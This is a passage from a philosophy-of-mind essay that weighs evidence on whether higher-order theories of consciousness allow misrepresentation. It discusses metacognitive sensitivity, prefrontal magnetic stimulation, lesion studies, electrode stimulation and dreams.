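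| Glance at a crowd | seeing crimson | "I am seeing red" | experience of red | conscious as red, but not as crimson |

The glance doesn't help us choose between these views, because they all allow an experience of red. The missed change is a much harder case for Gennaro and Wilberg. People miss changes very often in these experiments, so if missed changes were usually mismatches, Gennaro and Wilberg's view would imply that objects frequently lose their colour in experience while people go on describing them as coloured. Gennaro and Wilberg therefore have good reason to prefer Brinck and Kirkeby-Hinrup's explanation. If the visual state still represents the red hat, the woman's thought matches part of it, and they can agree that she experiences red.

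Dental fear would be a better test if researchers could establish that the patient had no pain state. Before the dentist's explanation, neither the vibration nor the fear would be conscious as what it is, because she represents both as pain. Afterwards, her thought would be accurate and both would become conscious. On Gennaro's and Wilberg's views, she should therefore begin to feel a vibration that she had not consciously felt before. But Rosenthal describes patients who felt something all along, first as pain and then as vibration. Their memories of the pain support this description, though a patient who had sincerely but wrongly judged that she was in pain might well have the same memories.

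## Metacognition and interference with prefrontal cortex

In Rosenthal's examples, whatever changed a person's report may also have changed her first-order state. Researchers could avoid this problem by disturbing the higher-order state without affecting sensory processing. If higher-order states depend on prefrontal cortex, magnetic pulses, electrical stimulation or brain damage there might do this.

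### What each view predicts

Suppose a woman's visual cortex is working normally while she looks at a red wall, but something interferes with her higher-order state. In the last row, the interference instead creates a higher-order state while she has no visual state of colour.

| Effect on the higher-order state | Appearance view | No-consciousness reply | First-order theories |
|---|---|---|---|
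| abolishes "I am seeing red" | no experience of red | no experience of red | experience of red, though she may not report it |
| changes it to "I am seeing green" | experience of green | no experience of colour | experience of red, with a mistaken judgement |
| creates "I am seeing red" with no target | experience of red | no experience of red | no experience of red, with a mistaken judgement |

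Rosenthal, Wilberg and Gennaro all expect an experience to disappear when the higher-order state about it does. Evidence that prefrontal damage abolishes visual experience would therefore support higher-order theories in general, but it would not help us choose between the appearance view and the no-consciousness reply. To help us choose, the interference would have to leave a person with a false higher-order state. This is hard to achieve, because a magnetic pulse or a stroke seems much more likely to weaken a state than to change its content, for example from red to green.

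### Measuring metacognitive sensitivity

Most of these experiments measure *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well a person's ratings of confidence or clarity distinguish her correct answers from her mistakes. Suppose two people each judge 100 faint shapes and get 75 right. One is highly confident about 60 of her correct answers and 5 of her mistakes. The other is highly confident about 48 of her correct answers and 16 of her mistakes, or 64 per cent of each. They are equally accurate and are highly confident about equally often, but only the first person's confidence helps predict whether she is right.

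People also find it easier to recognise their mistakes when the stimulus is clear, so a simple comparison between an easy task and a hard one would be misleading. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau developed a measure called meta-d′ to correct for this. It is the sensitivity (d′) that would produce the person's ratings if she rated her answers using all the information she had used to choose them. Researchers can then compare the two:

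metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

If a subject has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.2, her metacognitive efficiency is 0.6, so her confidence ratings reflect less information than her answers did. If an intervention lowers meta-d′ but not d′, it has probably affected how she evaluates her perceptions rather than how well she perceives.

### Magnetic stimulation

Lau and Richard Passingham found a possible target for interference in 2006. They created two conditions in which people identified a briefly shown figure equally well but more often said they had seen it in one condition than in the other. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, was more active in the condition with more reports of seeing the figure.

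In 2010, Elisabeth Rounis, Lau and colleagues used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in this area for up to 20 minutes. Participants saw two shapes side by side, each quickly followed by a star that made it hard to see. They said which shape was on which side and rated how clear the shapes were compared with other trials. After the stimulation, their clarity ratings and metacognitive sensitivity fell, but they identified which shape was on which side as well as before.

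The stimulation may have prevented some higher-order states from forming, so that participants more often saw the shapes nonconsciously. It may instead have caused a mismatch by making participants represent their visual states as less clear than they were. Or it may have affected only the ratings, as a first-order theorist would say. The no-consciousness reply fits the first explanation as well as the appearance view does, and nothing in the ratings favours the second explanation. A fall in metacognitive sensitivity doesn't favour the second explanation either, because it means that the ratings became a worse guide to accuracy, not that the shapes looked dimmer.

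The result is also uncertain. Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried to replicate it in two experiments. The first compared groups of people who received different kinds of stimulation, and the second compared the same people under different kinds. They found no metacognitive impairment in either. An impairment did appear when they included participants they had excluded because their answers were unsuitable for this type of analysis. They regarded that impairment as invalid, but critics objected that the exclusions had made a real effect harder to detect.

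In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor's group denies having ruled out a role for prefrontal cortex. Stimulation at safe levels may be too weak to affect such a subtle task, or the brain may adapt to it within seconds.

*Perceptual metacognition of human faces* concludes that metacognition of faces depends partly on lateral prefrontal cortex. Participants received 20 seconds of stimulation over that area in one session and over an area that processes touch in another. They then judged the orientation or emotion of faces that appeared for about a sixtieth of a second. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022), in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, still describe the evidence from brain stimulation as inconsistent. They planned two experiments to test whether stimulation affects how confident people are, how well their confidence tracks accuracy, or how much they rely on what they expect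 to see.

### Damage to prefrontal cortex

Brain damage can be more extensive than any disruption researchers could ethically cause with magnetic pulses. In 2009, Antoine Del Cul, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed a digit followed by a mask to patients with prefrontal damage. To report seeing the digit, the patients needed on average about 20 milliseconds more between the digit and the mask than healthy people did. Lau and Rosenthal cite evidence that such damage affects what patients report seeing more than how well they perform. In 2014, Stephen Fleming and colleagues found that patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex were worse at judging how confident to be about which of two circles contained more dots.

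In *Prefrontal lesion evidence against higher-order theories of consciousness*, Kozuch (2013) argues that effects like these are far too small. If a brain area produces the higher-order states that make vision conscious, destroying it should cause dramatic losses of visual experience. He finds no such losses in the medical literature. The largest study he discusses, by Robert Heath and colleagues in 1949, involved 23 psychiatric patients from whom surgeons had removed parts of the prefrontal cortex on both sides, including dorsolateral areas in three patients. The researchers tested the patients before and after the operation and found no loss of visual acuity, colour vision or any part of the visual field. None of the patients reported a change in visual experience.

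The tests alone are weak evidence, because many higher-order theorists think that people can do well on visual tasks using nonconscious first-order states. The patients' silence is harder to explain, since blindsight patients report a loss of vision, whereas Heath's patients seem to have read eye charts without finding anything odd. Kozuch acknowledges that people can fail to notice even losing half their visual field, and that prefrontal damage might impair introspection too. But he thinks careful testing would have revealed changes as striking as those he expects.

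Lau and Rosenthal reply that damage usually affects only one side, and that the other side can take over some of its work. They also mention a patient with extensive damage to both sides who was generally unresponsive, as if he had no conscious awareness. Kozuch answers that adults rarely recover a lost function completely, and that Heath's patients had damage on both sides. He also doubts that an unresponsive patient must lack experience. People with *akinetic mutism* lie or sit still and do not speak, but one woman who recovered said she had been able to follow conversations and had "nothing to say".

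Kozuch also describes patients who lost even more tissue, including a man whose surgeon removed most of the prefrontal cortex on both sides. The man became childish and boastful but showed no problems on visual tests. Brown, Lau and LeDoux, in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, object that arguments from such cases have sometimes relied on inaccurate anatomical details. These details matter because a small surviving area might still support some higher-order states, though it would have to support a great many if the patient's visual experience was really unchanged.

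### Missing content and changed content

In *Underwhelming force*, Kozuch (2021) explains in more detail what the damage should do, distinguishing an *absence* of conscious content from a *difference* in it. It is a difference if a woman starts experiencing green instead of red in the centre of her visual field, and an absence if she stops experiencing any colour there. Kozuch argues that losing higher-order states should cause absences, because on these theories a first-order state is conscious only if there is a higher-order state about it.

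Kozuch expects many such absences even after mild damage. Visual experience seems to include colours, shapes and distances at a huge number of points, and each needs a higher-order state or part of one. If even a tenth of these were missing, the loss would be large. Neighbouring prefrontal neurons often don't represent neighbouring parts of the visual field, and a single neuron can help represent different things at different times, so he expects the gaps to be scattered and to move around. A patient might stop experiencing the colour of one object and, a moment later, the shape of another.

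None of the studies that higher-order theorists cite comes close to this. In Del Cul's experiment, the patients may have lost the shape and identity of one digit but presumably still experienced the background where it had been. Kozuch thinks the stimulation in Rounis's experiment caused no absence, because participants saw the stars in the same place.

A defender of the appearance view could say that the damage made a higher-order state false instead of destroying it. The patient would then experience the mask's colour because her higher-order state wrongly represented her visual state as having that colour. Kozuch rejects this reply in a note. According to common explanations of masking, the visual state of the first stimulus is absent or weaker than the visual state of the mask. A higher-order state that represents her as seeing the mask would therefore be accurate.

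This is a good reason not to treat masking as misrepresentation. But Kozuch's argument that damage should cause absences assumes that damage reduces the number of higher-order states. It could instead make them less detailed, so that a patient represented herself as seeing a patterned carpet without representing each part of the pattern. She might then notice no gaps. This would help higher-order theorists explain the lesion evidence, but it wouldn't favour the appearance view, since a less detailed higher-order state can still be true.

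On the appearance view, patients should say that familiar things have strange colours or shapes if prefrontal damage often makes their higher-order states false. On versions of the no-consciousness reply that let people notice the missing experience, they should instead complain that colours or shapes have disappeared. The patients Kozuch describes report neither, so prefrontal damage probably doesn't often make higher-order states false.

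### Electrodes and the triggered pain

In a decisive experiment, scientists would identify the brain activity that constitutes a woman's higher-order thought "I am in pain", then trigger exactly this activity while she has no injury and no first-order state of pain. According to the appearance view, she would then be in pain in the sense that matters to her, because things would seem to her just as they would if she had burned her hand. Gennaro and Wilberg would say that she feels no pain, even if she sincerely told the scientists to stop.

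Her other behaviour might be strange. Rosenthal thinks that first-order sensations have many effects of their own, so she might say that her hand was burning but not pull it away. But this would only confirm that the first-order pain was missing, which the scientists already knew. To decide whether she was suffering, we would still need a reason to believe or doubt her report.

Surgeons come closest to this experiment when they treat severe epilepsy. They place electrodes in the brain of an awake patient and apply weak currents to find out what different areas do. *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness* describes how this can make people see flashes, hear voices or feel pain, and discusses a map of such effects in 67 patients. In these patients, stimulating sensory and motor areas often produced simple effects, while effects were rarer and more varied in areas further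 removed from the senses.

Lau and Rosenthal cite visual hallucinations caused by stimulating prefrontal cortex, though they accept that the stimulation may have acted through sensory areas. Raccah, Block and Fox, in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?*, review the wider evidence and find it unfavourable to higher-order theories. Stimulating the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate areas, on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes, fairly reliably changes experience, for example by causing emotions or smells. Stimulating the front and outer parts, where many theorists place higher-order states, seldom causes changes that patients can report. When it does, the effect is usually unrelated to what the patient is looking at.

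*Intrusive Thoughts Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation during Stereo-Electroencephalography* (Popa, Donos and colleagues, 2016) describes three patients who did report intrusive thoughts when surgeons stimulated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex or the nerve fibres beneath the prefrontal surface. These cases differ from the triggered pain because the patients were aware of their thoughts, whereas the woman in the thought experiment is unaware of her higher-order thought and it seems to her only that her hand hurts.

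The lack of visual effects is a problem for anyone who places higher-order states in these areas, including a defender of the no-consciousness reply who thinks that higher-order thoughts determine what people say. But a current that activates thousands of neurons at once may be very unlikely to produce an organised thought such as "I am seeing red", especially if the same neurons take part in many different representations, as Kozuch himself says. The current should still be able to disrupt existing higher-order states, unless unaffected areas compensate.

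If a patient did report seeing a face while surgeons stimulated prefrontal cortex, researchers could check whether the current had also created a visual state. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, stimulation sends signals along nerve fibres that electrodes elsewhere in the brain can record. If electrodes in face areas recorded no such signal and no activity typical of seeing a face, the report would be good evidence of an empty case. However, this test would require enough electrodes in the right places, and surgeons choose the places for medical reasons.

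### Are higher-order states prefrontal?

Brown and colleagues insist that higher-order theory is about the kinds of representation that consciousness requires, not about prefrontal cortex as such. They think prefrontal cortex plays a key role, but they also suggest that some prefrontal areas hold lower-order states, such as representations of emotions and memories, so a change in experience after prefrontal stimulation need not begin with a higher-order state.

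Gennaro departs further from the usual assumption by suggesting that prefrontal cortex is needed only for higher-order states about other higher-order states, as in introspection. If he is right, patients with prefrontal damage could keep their ordinary visual experience and have trouble only when they reflected on it. None of the evidence above would then count against his version of the no-consciousness reply. Kozuch objects that some of Gennaro's alternatives involve feedback within sensory areas, which first-order theorists also regard as the basis of experience. Gennaro would have to show that this feedback represents the person's own mental states.

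Miguel Ángel Sebastián argued in 2013 that dreams raise a similar problem. Dreamers have conscious experiences, yet the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is less active during the sleep in which most dreams seem to occur. If that area produces higher-order states, it is hard to see how dreams could be conscious. Like Dennett, Lau and Rosenthal raise the possibility that people don't experience their dreams. This option is awkward for Lau, who later argued against denying patients' hallucinations by comparing the denial with Dennett's suggestion.

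A better reply, from Brown and colleagues, is that higher-order theorists don't usually claim that more prefrontal activity means more consciousness, and a scan that shows less activity overall can't rule out the particular pattern that a higher-order state needs. On a theory Lau proposed, an underactive monitoring process might misclassify noise as a perception, which could help explain why dreams seem real. These replies protect the theory, but they also make brain scans less useful for testing it. Dreams don't favour either side of the misrepresentation debate, because both sides hold that a conscious dream requires a higher-order state.

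Kozuch argues in *An embarrassment of richnesses* that prefrontal cortex also represents too little. If higher-order states there supplied everything a person experiences, they would have to represent every colour, shape and movement in her visual experience at each moment. But the known functions of prefrontal cortex, such as attention, working memory and metacognition, deal with only a small part of what she sees. The visual details that working memory uses may not be stored in prefrontal cortex either.

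Kozuch directs this argument at the appearance view, but it also affects Wilberg and probably Gennaro. Wilberg's accuracy condition means that the higher-order thoughts in his theory need as much detail as those in Rosenthal's. Joint determination largely avoids the problem because it leaves the details to visual cortex. Block makes a related point about studies that decode what people see from prefrontal activity. The results may reflect thoughts people have after perceiving something. Theories that require higher-order monitoring also don't need prefrontal cortex to copy the content, since a pointer to the visual state would be enough.

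A 2025 study by the Cogitate Consortium bears on the same question, though it did not test higher-order theories. Supporters of the global workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory, agreed on their predictions beforehand. The researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people who looked at clearly visible faces, objects and letters for different lengths of time. Frontal areas carried information about what kind of thing people were seeing, but only limited information about some other features, such as which way a face was turned. People presumably experienced those features too, so the result fits Kozuch's claim that prefrontal cortex doesn't hold all the content of experience. However, a failure to decode a feature doesn't prove that the brain area doesn't represent it. Supporters of the workspace theory had predicted a general burst of prefrontal activity when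 a picture disappeared, but the study didn't find one. Higher-order theorists had made no such prediction.

### Poor confidence and mistaken experience

Effects on confidence are easier to find than any effect on experience, but they do not by themselves show misrepresentation, because a confidence rating and a higher-order thought are usually about different things. When one of Fleming's patients rates her confidence, she is judging whether she chose the circle with more dots. She may see both circles clearly, know that she does, and still not realize that she chose the wrong one. In that case, her higher-order thought "I am seeing two circles of dots" would be true.

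Brown and colleagues add that people are normally conscious of judging their own confidence, whereas the higher-order thoughts behind ordinary experience are nonconscious. Both may depend on some of the same brain processes, which would explain why researchers use confidence judgements to study higher-order thoughts. But damage could leave the higher-order thought accurate and disrupt only the later confidence judgement. For example, the person might forget how clear the stimulus was or use the rating scale inconsistently.

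Metacognition also extends well beyond perception. *Frontopolar theta oscillations link metacognition with prospective decision making* reports that rhythmic electrical stimulation at the front of the prefrontal cortex made people's confidence a better guide to how strongly they preferred one option to another. The stimulation improved their knowledge of their own preferences, but there is no reason to think it changed how anything looked to them.

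Lau and Rosenthal discuss an experiment in which people gave higher confidence ratings when they had answered correctly, even though they said they had not seen the target. They suggest that these people had a higher-order representation of *not* seeing the target. If that representation was false, these people were wrong about their own minds but still had good metacognitive sensitivity.

Metacognitive sensitivity can also be high when higher-order thoughts misrepresent. Suppose that a woman's higher-order thoughts always represented her visual states of red as green and her visual states of green as red, but correctly represented how strong each state was. She could have excellent metacognitive sensitivity and be wrong about both colours. Her confidence ratings would not reveal the error. Researchers would have to ask her what she was seeing and separately establish what her visual state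 represented.
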